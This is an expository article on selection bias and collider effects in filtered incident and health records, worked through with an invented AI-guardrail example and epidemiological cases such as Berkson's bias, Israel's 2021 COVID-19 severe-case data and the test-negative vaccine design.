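# Selection effects in safety and effectiveness claims from filtered incident and deployment records

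## How cases enter a record, and the terms needed to judge one

Claims that a product is safe, or that a safeguard works, often rest on records that hold only some of the relevant cases. A hospital database holds only people whom doctors admitted, a file of fatal crashes leaves out crashes that everyone survived, and an incident database holds only what somebody noticed and reported. Each of these is a filtered record, a set of cases in which some had a lower chance of appearing than others. The filter is whatever determines whether a case gets in, such as admission, detection, an editor or a legal threshold. A filter can remove many cases without biasing comparisons drawn from the record. But if the chance of getting in depends on what is being compared, the record can hide a benefit, show one that doesn't exist or reverse its direction. Epidemiologists, who have long had to work from hospital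 records, developed much of the theory.

### A safeguard that looks harmful

Suppose a company runs AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision. It runs 100,000 sessions with a guardrail, a restriction built into or around the system to prevent harmful actions, and another 100,000 without one. Serious failures occur in 1% of sessions with the guardrail (1,000) and 2% of sessions without it (2,000), so the guardrail halves the risk. But the guardrail also writes a log entry when something goes wrong, and people read the log, so 60% of the guarded failures enter the incident record, compared with only 20% of the unguarded ones. The record therefore holds 600 guarded failures and 400 unguarded ones. Anyone who divides each figure by 100,000 sessions will wrongly conclude that the guardrail raises the risk by half.

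The treatment is the thing whose effect is claimed, here the guardrail; elsewhere it might be a vaccine, an airbag or an AI tool. The outcome is the event of interest, here a serious failure. Sessions measure the amount of use, and so the opportunities for harm. An analyst divides events by sessions, as one might divide crashes by miles driven. The relative risk is the risk of the outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. The true relative risk is 1% over 2%, or 0.5, while the recorded one is 0.6% over 0.4%, or 1.5. Effectiveness is one minus the relative risk, expressed as a percentage of harm prevented, so the true figure is 50% and the recorded one is minus 50%. The recording probability is the chance that a case of a given kind enters the record, here 0.6 for guarded failures and 0.2 for unguarded ones. The selection factor is the number by which the filter multiplies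 the true relative risk, here 0.6 over 0.2, or 3.

The odds ratio is the odds of failure in guarded sessions divided by the odds in unguarded ones, where the odds are the number of sessions that fail divided by the number that don't. The guarded odds are 1,000 to 99,000 and the unguarded odds are 2,000 to 98,000, so the odds ratio is 0.495. This is almost the same as the relative risk because failures are rare. If 20% of guarded sessions and 40% of unguarded ones failed, the relative risk would still be 0.5, but the odds ratio would fall to 0.375. Researchers use the odds ratio, though it is less intuitive, because they often collect the cases and only a sample of the non-cases, and they can calculate an odds ratio from such data but not a risk.

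The record is misleading because whether a session appears in it depends on both failure and the guardrail. Only failures can be reported, and the guardrail makes a report more likely. A variable that two others influence is called a collider. Looking only at cases with one value of a collider can make the two influences appear related when they are not, or distort a real relation between them. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) illustrates this with heart disease. Suppose that a genetic variant and smoking both cause it but are unrelated to each other. Among heart patients, people without the variant will be smokers more often than people with it, since something else must have caused their disease. If the two were the only causes, every patient without the variant would be a smoker. The statistician Joseph Berkson had already described the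 same effect in hospitals, where two diseases that are unrelated in the population can appear related among inpatients because both affect the chance of admission.

There is some disagreement over what to call the guardrail problem. Strictly, an unreported failure is a measurement error if it stays in the tally as a safe session and selection if it drops out of the data. The distinction hardly matters with an outcome this rare, because dropping the unreported failures from the session counts only changes the recorded relative risk from 1.5 to 1.48. Lu, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a clearer definition of selection bias when estimating causal effects*, call existing definitions of selection bias ambiguous and propose measuring it as a departure from the true effect in the population before selection. That seems the right standard for judging a record under either label.

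Hospitals provide a similar, real case. They can give surgical patients treatment to prevent blood clots in the veins, and a widely used quality measure counts the clots. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, found that hospitals with higher quality scores gave more preventive treatment but had higher clot rates, even after adjustment for the patients' risk. Clot rates also rose with the use of imaging. *VTE rate does not accurately measure quality care*, an MDedge news report on the study, gives rates of 5.0 clots per 1,000 discharges at the hospitals that scanned least and 13.5 at those that scanned most. Looking harder for clots probably explains a fair part of the higher rates, since it is otherwise hard to see why better prevention would go with more clots. The correlation with imaging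 is not proof by itself, because a hospital whose patients really have more clots would also order more scans.

### Other ways to arrive at 600 against 400

The same two numbers fit quite different states of the world, and the repairs differ too.

Suppose the guarded product had 150,000 sessions and the unguarded one 100,000, that 2% of sessions fail in both, and that 20% of failures in both reach the record. The record again holds 600 and 400, although this guardrail has no effect. Here the comparison misleads because it leaves out how much each product was used, and finding out the number of sessions would fix it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, observe that raw counts of AI incidents mix together how readily people notice and report harm, how widely people use the system, and how often a given amount of use does harm. Surgeons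 encountered the same problem earlier. *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery*, which describes a pilot scheme for recording complications, reminds readers that "No report does not equal no occurrence" and asks that reports state what staff monitored and how often the complication did not occur.

The denominator of a rate can also be filtered. Mengesha and colleagues found that, among security incidents at large financial firms in Verizon's annual breach report, about 87% in one edition and 96% in the next were confirmed data breaches. They doubt that nearly every incident ends in a breach. More likely, disclosure rules lead firms to report breaches while they handle harmless incidents internally, so the ratio of breaches to recorded incidents reflects what firms report.

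Confounding can produce 600 failures against 400 even when the record is complete. Suppose again that each side has 100,000 sessions. Risky work fails 2.2% of the time without the guardrail and 1.1% with it, while routine work fails 0.2% of the time without it and 0.1% with it. The company uses the guardrail mainly for risky work, so half of the guarded sessions are risky, compared with a tenth of the unguarded ones. The guarded side then has 550 failures on risky work and 50 on routine work, and the unguarded side has 220 and 180. The guardrail halves the risk in both kinds of work but looks harmful overall because the guarded sessions were riskier to begin with. Comparing risky sessions with risky sessions and routine with routine corrects the error.

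Neither repair would have helped with the original example, where the session counts were complete and the two groups could have been alike in every respect. Correcting for selection requires information about the filter. Hernán and colleagues distinguish confounding from selection bias by causal structure. Confounding comes from a common cause of treatment and outcome, while selection bias comes from restricting attention to cases that share a common effect of treatment and outcome, or of their causes. Analysts should therefore adjust for a common cause but not for a common effect, because adjusting for a common effect can create the bias they wanted to avoid.

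Confounding and selection bias are easy to mix up because they can share a name. "Healthy worker bias" sometimes refers to confounding, where factory workers die less often than the general public because healthier people get factory jobs. It can also refer to selection, where a study of a chemical follows only people who are still at work, but both the chemical and poor health drive people out of work. Often the collider is inclusion in the data set. *Addressing Selection and Confounding Biases in Dental Claims Data* examines gum treatment and diabetes. Patients appear in its database only if they have both dental cover, which documents the treatment, and medical cover, which documents the diagnosis, so the collider is "being present in the database".

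Random assignment removes confounding, since chance decides who gets the treatment, but it does not prevent selection afterwards. Hernán and colleagues point out that patients drop out of trials after randomisation, and if side effects and severe illness both lead people to drop out, comparing those who remain gives a biased result. A company that assigned its guardrail by coin toss and then counted failures from voluntary reports would still find 600 against 400.

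An unrepresentative record can still be useful. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, warns against assuming selection bias just because a study did not draw a random sample of the public. The classic work on smoking and lung cancer, for example, followed British doctors. In the guardrail example, if 20% of both guarded and unguarded failures reached the record, it would hold 200 guarded failures and 400 unguarded ones. The failure rates would be five times too low, but the relative risk would be exactly right. It is a mistake, however, to expect equal reporting by default. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that researchers often accept that selection distorts estimates of how common something is, but wrongly assume that it leaves associations more or less intact.

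### Six stages on the way to a public database

A recording probability of 0.6 or 0.2 is the combined result of several steps. In an appendix, Mengesha and colleagues list six that an AI incident must pass before it appears in a public database, and say that the biases along the way "compound multiplicatively". They give no formula, but by ordinary probability the chance of being recorded is the chance of passing detection, times the chance that a detected case passes attribution, and so on through the last step. The table splits the guardrail example in this way. The figures are invented, and each percentage is a share of the cases left after the previous row.

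| Stage | What has to happen | Guarded failures left | Unguarded failures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can notice it | 900 (90%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 840 (93%) | 1,120 (93%) |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 800 (95%) | 900 (80%) |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 675 (84%) | 450 (50%) |
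| Capture | The database picks up the report | 630 (93%) | 420 (93%) |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident | 600 (95%) | 400 (95%) |

Attribution, capture and scope remove the same share of cases from both groups, so they shrink the record without distorting the comparison. The other three stages do distort it, though each has a modest effect on its own. Guarded failures are 1.5 times as likely to pass detection, about 1.2 times as likely to pass recording and about 1.7 times as likely to pass disclosure. Multiplying the unrounded ratios shows that guarded failures are 3 times as likely to pass all three stages.

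The way cases are detected can, by itself, greatly change how many are counted. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a meta-analysis, pooled four groups of patients whose doctors tested for clots only when they suspected one, and found clots in 5.5%. The figure was 15.1% in a group that had an ultrasound scan on day 7, and 20.7% in a group scanned twice a week. Each of the two higher figures comes from a single group, so differences between the patients may explain part of the rise. It is also unclear how much the extra clots matter, because routine scanning finds more clots in the deep veins without reducing the number that lodge in the lungs.

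Public health agencies also run this multiplication backwards to estimate total infections from reported ones. By 23 July 2009, American states had reported 43,677 laboratory-confirmed infections with the new H1N1 influenza. *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009* describes a model that works back from this count by adjusting for whether the sick person sought care, a clinician took a specimen, someone sent it for confirmation, the laboratory detected the virus, and the result was reported. These corrections are uncertain because the multiplication is exact only if each proportion describes the people who got through the previous step, and the modellers had to take ranges from earlier studies, community surveys, a ten-state telephone survey and outbreak investigations in Chicago and Delaware. The raw record would also have been a poor guide to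 severity, because it included 5,009 hospital admissions, or 11% of the confirmed infections, but left out people who stayed at home with a mild fever.

### What to write down before calculating

Judging a claim starts with its wording, which determines how much one needs to know about the filter. "Fewer than 1% of sessions fail" is a claim about a rate, so checking it requires knowing the recording probability. For a claim about relative risk, such as "The guardrail halves failures," one only needs to know that the filter records guarded and unguarded failures with the same probability, even if that probability is low.

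The next term is the population, which is the group that existed before the filter acted. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for specifying it: among [subjects] that [had the opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]? For the guardrail, the question might be: among agent sessions that could change files, across all the company's customers, how many deleted data without permission per calendar year? Analysts often end up describing the sessions in the incident record instead, but those are never the population.

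The template is modeled on the PICO question from evidence-based medicine (patient, intervention, comparison, outcome), but it has no slot for a comparison. A claim that a treatment works needs one. For a guardrail, the comparison could be the same kind of work over the same period without the guardrail, with the same people looking equally hard for failures. If the only available comparison is last year's sessions without the guardrail, and the company introduced logging this year, it is better to know that before calculating any rates.

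The last question is who had no chance of being in the record. An analyst can correct for a low recording probability if its size is known. But a probability of zero at any of the six stages makes the whole product zero, and no multiplier can recover those cases. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Nobody there can afford to bring a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. In the guardrail example, the equivalent would be a failure that wipes the log.

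## Calculating how far a filter can move a relative risk

A filter's effect on a comparison depends on four recording probabilities, one for each combination of treatment and outcome. Write them as s11, s10, s01 and s00, where the first digit is 1 for treated cases and the second is 1 for cases with the outcome. So s10 is the chance that a treated case without the outcome enters the record. If A, B, C and D are the true numbers of each kind of case, the record holds these numbers:

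| | With the outcome | Without the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | s11 × A | s10 × B |
| Untreated | s01 × C | s00 × D |

The true odds ratio is (A × D) / (B × C). Anyone who has only the record will calculate (s11 × A × s00 × D) / (s10 × B × s01 × C). Separating the probabilities from the counts gives

recorded odds ratio = true odds ratio × (s11 × s00) / (s10 × s01).

The last fraction is the selection factor. The result is old, and Jiang and Ding (2016) give a short proof in *The Directions of Selection Bias*. The factor does not include the true counts, so it is the same whether the outcome is rare or common. Halving all four probabilities also leaves it unchanged. Dividing a recorded odds ratio by the factor recovers the true odds ratio, a correction that *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* applies to severe COVID-19.

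The guardrail's incident record can't go straight into this formula, because it contains no successful sessions. Both s10 and s00 are zero, and the factor becomes zero divided by zero. But the company knows how many sessions it ran. If N guarded sessions each fail with probability R, the record holds s11 × R × N guarded failures, and dividing by N leaves s11 × R. The same step on the unguarded side gives

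recorded relative risk = true relative risk × s11 / s01.

With the guardrail's figures, the recorded relative risk is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2, or 1.5. A treatment that halves the risk looks useless once its failures are twice as likely to enter the record as failures without it. One that prevents 90% of failures would look useless only if its failures were ten times as likely to be recorded. Errors in the session counts also affect the result. If the company missed a fifth of its guarded sessions, the recorded relative risk would be too high by a further factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25.

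### Filters that leave the odds ratio alone

If recording depends on the treatment but not on the outcome, then s11 equals s10, s01 equals s00, and the selection factor is 1. *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias* works through this case for an osteoarthritis trial in primary care. At six months, the trial had data on 374 of 3,041 potentially eligible patients in the intervention arm (12.3%) and 680 of 4,238 in the control arm (16.0%). The odds ratio for severe pain comes to 1.39, which favors the control arm. If pain did not affect who joined and stayed within each arm, the odds ratio for all eligible patients is also 1.39, despite the unequal percentages. But if patients in severe pain were equally likely to take part in both arms, patients without severe pain must have been less likely to take part in the intervention arm, and the intervention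 looks worse than it was.

The guardrail record does not belong in this harmless category, because the guardrail changed the chance of a report only for failures. The session counts were complete on both sides, so no matching share of successful sessions was missing.

Recording can also depend on the outcome alone. Case-control studies are designed this way, taking most of the people with a disease and few of those without it. Then s11 equals s01, s10 equals s00, and the factor is again 1, as long as the choice of controls (the people without the disease) is unrelated to the treatment.

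In 1954, when the evidence against cigarettes came largely from hospital patients, Kraus defended such data in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic*. He argued that a smoker with lung cancer goes to hospital because of the cancer, not the smoking. One of his invented populations has a million people, about 60% of them smokers, and 1,000 cases of lung cancer, 800 of them in smokers. The odds ratio is 2.67. Suppose hospitals hold half of the people with lung cancer and 0.5% of everyone else. The hospital sample then has 400 smokers and 100 non-smokers with lung cancer, and 2,997 smokers and 1,998 non-smokers as controls. The odds ratio is still 2.67, but the sample greatly overstates the risks. About 12% of its smokers have lung cancer, compared with 0.13% of smokers in the population. A relative risk calculated from the sample would be 2.47.

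Kraus also showed how the protection can fail. Suppose that smoking causes some of the control diseases, so that hospitals hold 1.4% of the smokers without lung cancer instead of 0.5%. The selection factor is now (0.5 × 0.005) / (0.014 × 0.5), or 0.36, and the recorded odds ratio drops to 0.95, so the choice of controls hides a strong real effect. Kraus thought that for smoking this error could only lower the odds ratio, since smoking was unlikely to protect people against the control diseases. If so, repeated positive findings from hospitals were believable.

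Recording can depend on both treatment and outcome without changing the odds ratio, as long as the two influences multiply. Suppose guarded sessions are twice as likely as unguarded ones to enter a record, and failures ten times as likely as successes. If s00 is 0.04, the other probabilities are 0.08 for guarded successes, 0.4 for unguarded failures and 0.8 for guarded failures, and the factor is (0.8 × 0.04) / (0.08 × 0.4) = 1. However strong the two influences are, the odds ratio changes only if they interact, meaning that their joint effect differs from the product of their separate effects. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, show that the error in the log odds ratio equals this interaction on the log scale. The same holds for the rate ratio when the outcome is a count that follows a Poisson distribution,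 the usual model for counts of independent events.

The multiplying filter above preserves the odds ratio but distorts the relative risk. In the earlier example, 20% of sessions fail with the guardrail and 40% fail without it, so the true relative risk is 0.5 and the true odds ratio is 0.375. From 1,000 sessions of each kind, the filter lets through 160 failures and 64 successes with the guardrail, and 160 failures and 24 successes without it. The odds ratio in the record is still 0.375, but the failure rates are 71% and 87%, which gives a relative risk of 0.82. Gkatzionis and colleagues prove that the error in a relative risk generally depends on how strongly the outcome affects recording, as well as on the interaction. The odds ratio is therefore safer to calculate when the record includes successes and the outcome is common.

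### Berkson's hospital patients

The influences of treatment and outcome on inclusion often don't multiply, because each provides a separate way into the record. *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) works out the consequences for hospital patients. In its example, as Kraus retells it, an investigator wants to know whether gallbladder disease helps to cause diabetes. The investigator might check whether gallbladder disease is more common in hospital patients with diabetes than in those with refractive errors (faults in the focusing of the eye). Each disease brings people to hospital at its own rate, and somebody with two diseases has two chances of admission, which is enough to create a false association among patients.

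The same arithmetic applies to a medicine that has no effect on a disease. Suppose a hospital admits 2% of people for unrelated reasons, the medicine's side effects send 10% of its users to the hospital, and the disease sends 50% of those who have it. If these routes are independent, the hospital admits 2% of untreated healthy people and 11.8% of treated healthy people (1 − 0.90 × 0.98). Among people with the disease, it admits 51% of the untreated and 55.9% of the treated. Suppose also that 10,000 people use the medicine, 10,000 don't, and 10% of each group has the disease.

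| | Ill, population | Not ill, population | Ill, hospital | Not ill, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 1,000 | 9,000 | 559 | 1,062 |
| Untreated | 1,000 | 9,000 | 510 | 180 |

The true odds ratio is 1, but among hospital patients it is (0.559 × 0.02) / (0.118 × 0.51), or about 0.19. Anyone who read that as a relative risk would conclude that a useless medicine prevents 81% of the disease. The medicine multiplies a healthy person's chance of admission by almost six but adds little to an ill person's, since about half of ill people would be admitted without it. Untreated healthy people, who should make up most of the comparison, are nearly absent from the hospital sample.

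Accounts of Berkson's example disagree about its direction. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) describes gallbladder disease as appearing to go with milder diabetes, whereas Jiang and Ding report that Berkson's own numbers produced a positive association. Either can happen, depending on the control group. Suppose that gallbladder disease, diabetes and refractive errors independently lead to hospital admission for 20%, 5% and 25% of the people who have them. Gallbladder disease then raises the chance of admission from 5% to 24% for someone with diabetes, but only from 25% to 40% for someone with refractive errors. The selection factor is (0.24 × 0.25) / (0.40 × 0.05), or 3. If the rates for diabetes and refractive errors are swapped, the factor is one third.

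Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes a reversal of this kind in a study of hospitalized children that tested whether malaria makes salmonella infection more likely. When the controls were children without a bacterial infection, the odds ratio was 0.4, as if malaria protected against salmonella. When the controls had some other bacterial infection, it was 1.9, which fits the other evidence that malaria raises the risk. Malaria by itself puts children in hospital, so one would expect it to be common among controls without a bacterial infection.

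Death can also act as the filter. In *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician recalls a pathologist's claim, based on autopsies, that people with hardened arteries had less cancer. He and the physician Willem van der Linden used a small numerical example to show that different death rates from the two diseases could produce this pattern even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

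The assumption that routes to admission are independent is untested, though, as Kraus acknowledged. One set of figures in Catalog of Bias suggests that it can be badly wrong. Interviews with random samples of the general population found practically no association between respiratory disease and disease affecting movement, with an odds ratio of 1.06. Among the people in those samples who had been in hospital during the previous six months, the odds ratio was 4.06. Dividing 4.06 by 1.06 gives a selection factor of about 3.8. Independent routes would have given a factor below 1 here, because the comparison was with everyone who lacked the disease. Taken at face value, the factor means that people with both diseases went into hospital nearly four times as often as multiplying the two separate effects would predict, perhaps because having both makes each harder to manage at home.

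Sometimes an analyst can work out the direction of the bias without knowing the four probabilities. Jiang and Ding prove that if treatment and outcome both make recording more likely, and their joint effect is no greater than the sum of their separate effects, the recorded odds ratio is either right or too low. They apply this to a study in which mothers' use of antibiotics in pregnancy had an odds ratio of 1.42 with sudden infant death. If antibiotic use and infant death both raised the chance of being in the study, without reinforcing each other, the true odds ratio is at least 1.42. Under these conditions the records don't exaggerate the harm of a treatment, but they may exaggerate the benefit of a safeguard, because an odds ratio that is too low makes it look more protective than it is.

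### When a common cause does the selecting

Epidemiologists draw these situations as causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. In the guardrail example, arrows run from both the guardrail and the failure into the collider, "recorded". A variable can also affect the collider indirectly, through another variable. Hernán and colleagues describe a case-control study of oestrogen and heart attacks in which many of the controls are women with hip fractures. Oestrogen protects against fractures, so these controls are less likely than other women to take it. Oestrogen will then look like a cause of heart attacks even if it has no effect on them.

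It is enough for a cause of the outcome to influence recording, even if the outcome itself does not. Among Hernán and colleagues' trial dropouts, for instance, the severity of the illness determines who leaves, well before anyone knows the outcome.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions with a guardrail and 10,000 without. Half the tasks on each side are hard. Hard tasks fail 20% of the time and easy ones 2%, with or without the guardrail. Without knowing which sessions failed, staff review half of all guarded sessions, half of the unguarded sessions on hard tasks, and only 5% of the unguarded sessions on easy tasks. They find 550 failures in 5,000 guarded sessions (11%) and 505 in 2,750 unguarded ones (18.4%), so a guardrail that does nothing seems to prevent 40% of failures. This happens because hard tasks make up a larger share of the reviewed unguarded sessions. Comparing guarded and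 unguarded sessions separately for hard and easy tasks would remove the error, if the record includes each task's difficulty.

Graphs are good for finding such routes but don't show the size of the distortion. The arrows are the same whether the influences multiply, which leaves the odds ratio unchanged, or act as separate routes into hospital, which cuts it by four fifths in the example above. Hernán and colleagues acknowledge that standard graphs do not represent interactions, so the arithmetic is still necessary.

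### The severity trap

A complete record of incidents can also mislead if someone uses it to judge how serious incidents have become. Suppose a guardrail cuts mild incidents from 1,000 to 200 and severe ones from 100 to 50, over the same number of sessions. The proportion of incidents that are severe rises from 9% (100 out of 1,100) to 20% (50 out of 250). A report that this proportion has more than doubled would be accurate but sound like bad news, even though the number of severe incidents has halved.

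The filter here keeps only sessions with an incident, and the guardrail affects whether a session has one. The odds that an incident is severe rose from 100:1,000 to 50:200, an odds ratio of 2.5. This equals the relative risk of a severe incident (0.5) divided by that of a mild one (0.2). The severe share therefore reflects how the guardrail's effect on severe incidents compares with its effect on mild ones, not whether either became rarer. The share can also fall when a product makes things worse. If mild incidents rose from 1,000 to 3,000 and severe ones from 100 to 150, the severe share would fall from 9% to 5% even though severe incidents increased by half.

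The "obesity paradox" in medicine may be a long-standing example. Obesity is associated with higher mortality in the general population, but often with lower mortality among people who already have a chronic disease. Gkatzionis and colleagues mention collider bias as one proposed explanation. If obesity causes some cases of the disease, patients who are not obese must more often have become ill from other causes, some of which may be more dangerous.

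Dividing the number of severe incidents by the number of sessions corrects the guardrail comparison, because it leaves mild incidents out of the calculation. This works only if the definition of "severe" stays the same after the guardrail is introduced and severe incidents are equally likely to be detected before and after.

### How large the distortion was in simulated COVID-19 studies

The examples so far use recording probabilities chosen for illustration. In *Exploring the impact of selection bias in observational studies of COVID-19*, Millard, Fernández-Sanlés and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what effect realistic ones would have. They simulated studies of whether a higher body mass index (weight relative to height) raises the risk of infection, using two British cohorts as a basis. Infection status came from a questionnaire in the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children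 (ALSPAC) and from test results in UK Biobank. The table shows the results when body mass index had no true effect and the analysis used only people whose infection status was known. Odds ratios are per standard deviation of body mass index, and the last column gives the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value.

| Cohort simulated | Interaction between body mass and infection | Odds ratio found (truth: 1) | Intervals containing the truth |
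|---|---|---|---|
| ALSPAC | None | 1.00 | 94% |
| ALSPAC | "Plausible" | 1.05 | 85% |
| ALSPAC | "Extreme" | 1.14 | 37% |
| UK Biobank | None | 1.00 | 96% |
| UK Biobank | "Plausible" | 0.85 | 3% |
| UK Biobank | "Extreme" | 0.78 | 0% |

The distortion was negligible without an interaction, even though only about 4% of the simulated UK Biobank participants had a known infection status. When there was an interaction, the error matched the formula almost exactly. These errors look modest, but the confidence intervals don't account for them. UK Biobank is the much larger cohort, so its intervals are narrow, and in the "plausible" scenario nearly all of them excluded the true value.

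Many real studies count everyone without a positive test as uninfected, and Millard and colleagues simulated this approach too. As in the guardrail record, it divides a filtered count of events by a complete count of people, so any effect of body mass on testing passes directly into the result. In the UK Biobank simulation with no interaction, the odds ratio came out at about 1.17 when the true value was 1. With the "plausible" interaction, the two errors largely cancelled and the result was 1.03. Neither comparison group was reliably better.

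In the simulations of deaths, the record included everyone who died with COVID-19 but only those survivors who had tested positive. Heavier people were more likely to be tested, so they were overrepresented among the recorded survivors but not among the recorded deaths. In the formula, s11 and s01 are both 1 while s10 is larger than s00, which pushes the factor below 1. Higher body mass therefore appeared to protect against death, with an odds ratio of 0.85, and only 33% of the intervals contained the true value of 1. An incident record that includes every catastrophe but only some of the lesser cases can have the same error.

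Millard and colleagues were uncertain about some of their inputs, and they simulated only the selection that came from testing, not the earlier selection into UK Biobank, which only 5.5% of the people invited had joined. Chung and Lin (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias*, measured a selection factor directly, using a Taiwanese health survey of 15,247 adults. The odds ratio for a recent proctoscopy, an examination of the rectum, in smokers compared with non-smokers was 0.69 in the full sample and 0.76 among the 88% who agreed to let researchers link their answers to insurance records, so the factor was about 1.1. Few records of incidents or failures capture close to 88% of what happened, and a guardrail that writes its own log probably affects what gets recorded far more than smoking affects consent to record linkage.

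## Estimating effectiveness when only hospitalised or fatal cases are recorded

A list of severely ill patients shows how many had the treatment and how many did not, but it leaves out everyone who stayed well, so it is not enough on its own to calculate a risk or an odds ratio. Epidemiologists have three established ways to supply the missing comparison data. The screening method uses population figures, the test-negative design uses patients who had the same symptoms from another cause, and the matched-pair design uses a second person in the same crash. Each depends on an assumption about how people came to be in the record.

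### Comparing cases with the population

The screening method needs only two figures: c, the treated share of the cases, and p, the treated share of the population that the cases came from. The statistician Paddy Farrington set out the formula in *Estimation of vaccine effectiveness using the screening method* (1993):

effectiveness = 1 − [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p].

The formula comes from comparing the number of treated and untreated cases. In a population of M people, where treated people have risk R1 and untreated people have risk R0, there will be p × M × R1 treated cases and (1 − p) × M × R0 untreated cases. Dividing the first by the second cancels M and gives c / (1 − c) = [p / (1 − p)] × (R1 / R0). Multiplying both sides by (1 − p) / p then gives the relative risk, R1 / R0.

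Suppose 80% of a population is vaccinated, and 60% of patients with a disease are. The odds of vaccination are 4 in the population and 1.5 among patients, so the relative risk is 1.5 / 4, or 0.375, and effectiveness is 62.5%. If the vaccine did nothing, 80% of patients would be vaccinated, so the fact that most patients are vaccinated does not show that the vaccine has failed.

The estimate depends heavily on p, the vaccinated share of the population. If p is 70% instead of 80%, the same patients give an effectiveness of 36%. Errors in p matter more as coverage approaches 100%, because a small miscount of the unvaccinated is then a large proportional error. Moving p from 95% to 97% cuts the estimated relative risk by about 40%. The vaccinated shares of the patients and the population must also describe the same people. If p includes children who could not have the vaccine, or comes from a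 month before many of the patients had their second dose, the comparison is wrong even if both figures are accurate.

The method also assumes that treated and untreated cases are equally likely to enter the record. If they aren't, the formula leaves the selection factor in the result. For the guardrail's incident record, where c is 60% and p is 50%, the formula again gives a wrong effectiveness of minus 50%. The screening method works best for outcomes so serious that nearly every case reaches the record by the same route, which is one reason to apply it to severe illness rather than mild infections.

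### Israel's severe COVID-19 cases in August 2021

In the summer of 2021, Israel had vaccinated most of its adults, and more than half of its severely ill COVID-19 patients were fully vaccinated. Many people took this as evidence that the vaccine no longer worked. Jeffrey Morris, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, used the health ministry's counts for 15 August to show why the figure wasn't evidence of that. The table leaves out people who had received only one dose.

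| Age | Unvaccinated people | Vaccinated people | Severe cases, unvaccinated | Severe cases, vaccinated | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 49 | 1,116,834 | 3,501,118 | 43 | 11 | 91.8% |
| 50 and over | 186,078 | 2,133,516 | 171 | 290 | 85.2% |
| All | 1,302,912 | 5,634,634 | 214 | 301 | 67.5% |

For all ages together, c is 301 out of 515, or 58%, and p is 81%, so the formula gives an effectiveness of 67.5%. This is lower than the figure for either age group, which seems impossible for an average of the two.

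It happens because the vaccinated were much older. People of 50 and over made up 38% of the vaccinated but only 14% of the unvaccinated, and among unvaccinated people, the older group had severe illness at about 24 times the rate of the younger one. Age therefore confounds the figure for all ages. One way to remove the confounding is to apply the unvaccinated rate for each age group to the vaccinated, which gives about 2,095 expected severe cases. The vaccinated had 301, which makes the effectiveness 86%.

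Two age bands are still crude. The older one groups people of 55 with people of 90, so if the oldest are also the most vaccinated, some of the same error remains. Farrington addresses this with a regression that assigns each case the vaccine coverage of its own group, which lets an analyst use many narrow groups at once. The difficulty is getting the coverage figures. Countries usually have figures for vaccine coverage by age, but they may not have them for people with heart failure, or for how many unvaccinated people have already had the infection and are partly protected by it.

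Coverage among older Israelis was also so high that small errors in measuring it would noticeably change the effectiveness estimate. It is 92% in the table. If it was really 90%, with the same patients, effectiveness in this group would have been 81%, and at 95% it would have been 91%. The vaccine still looks useful at all of these figures, but it would be unwise to read much into a difference of a few points between age groups or between months.

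### Comparing patients who test positive with patients who test negative

People who get vaccinated may be quicker to see a doctor when they fall ill. Their infections then enter the record more often, and the screening method understates the vaccine's effectiveness. The test-negative design tries to reduce this bias by including only people who went to a doctor. Researchers take patients with the same symptoms, test all of them for the disease, and compare vaccination rates between those who test positive and those who test negative.

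Suppose there are 10,000 vaccinated and 10,000 unvaccinated people. Influenza infects 200 of the vaccinated and 400 of the unvaccinated, so the vaccine halves the risk. Other viruses give the same symptoms to 1,000 people in each group. Vaccinated people see a doctor for 60% of these illnesses and unvaccinated people for 30%. The clinic then sees these patients:

| | Test positive for influenza | Test negative |
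|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 120 | 600 |
| Unvaccinated | 120 | 300 |

Among patients who test negative for influenza, 600 are vaccinated and 300 are unvaccinated. Since the two groups are the same size, this shows that vaccinated people seek care twice as often when they are ill with something the vaccine doesn't affect. Influenza cases alone would hide the vaccine's benefit, because each group has 120. The odds ratio is (120 × 300) / (600 × 120), or 0.5, which is the true relative risk. Calculating it doesn't require measuring how readily either group seeks care, because that tendency affects the positive and negative counts equally and cancels.

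The cancellation requires the vaccine to have no effect on the other illnesses, and the gap in care-seeking between vaccinated and unvaccinated people to be the same for influenza as for everything else. The second condition could easily fail. If vaccination makes influenza milder, so that vaccinated people with influenza see a doctor only 40% of the time, the clinic has 80 vaccinated positives instead of 120 and the effectiveness comes out at 67%. This is too high as an estimate of protection against infection, though it may be a fair estimate of protection against influenza bad enough to need a doctor. A study should specify which of the two it means.

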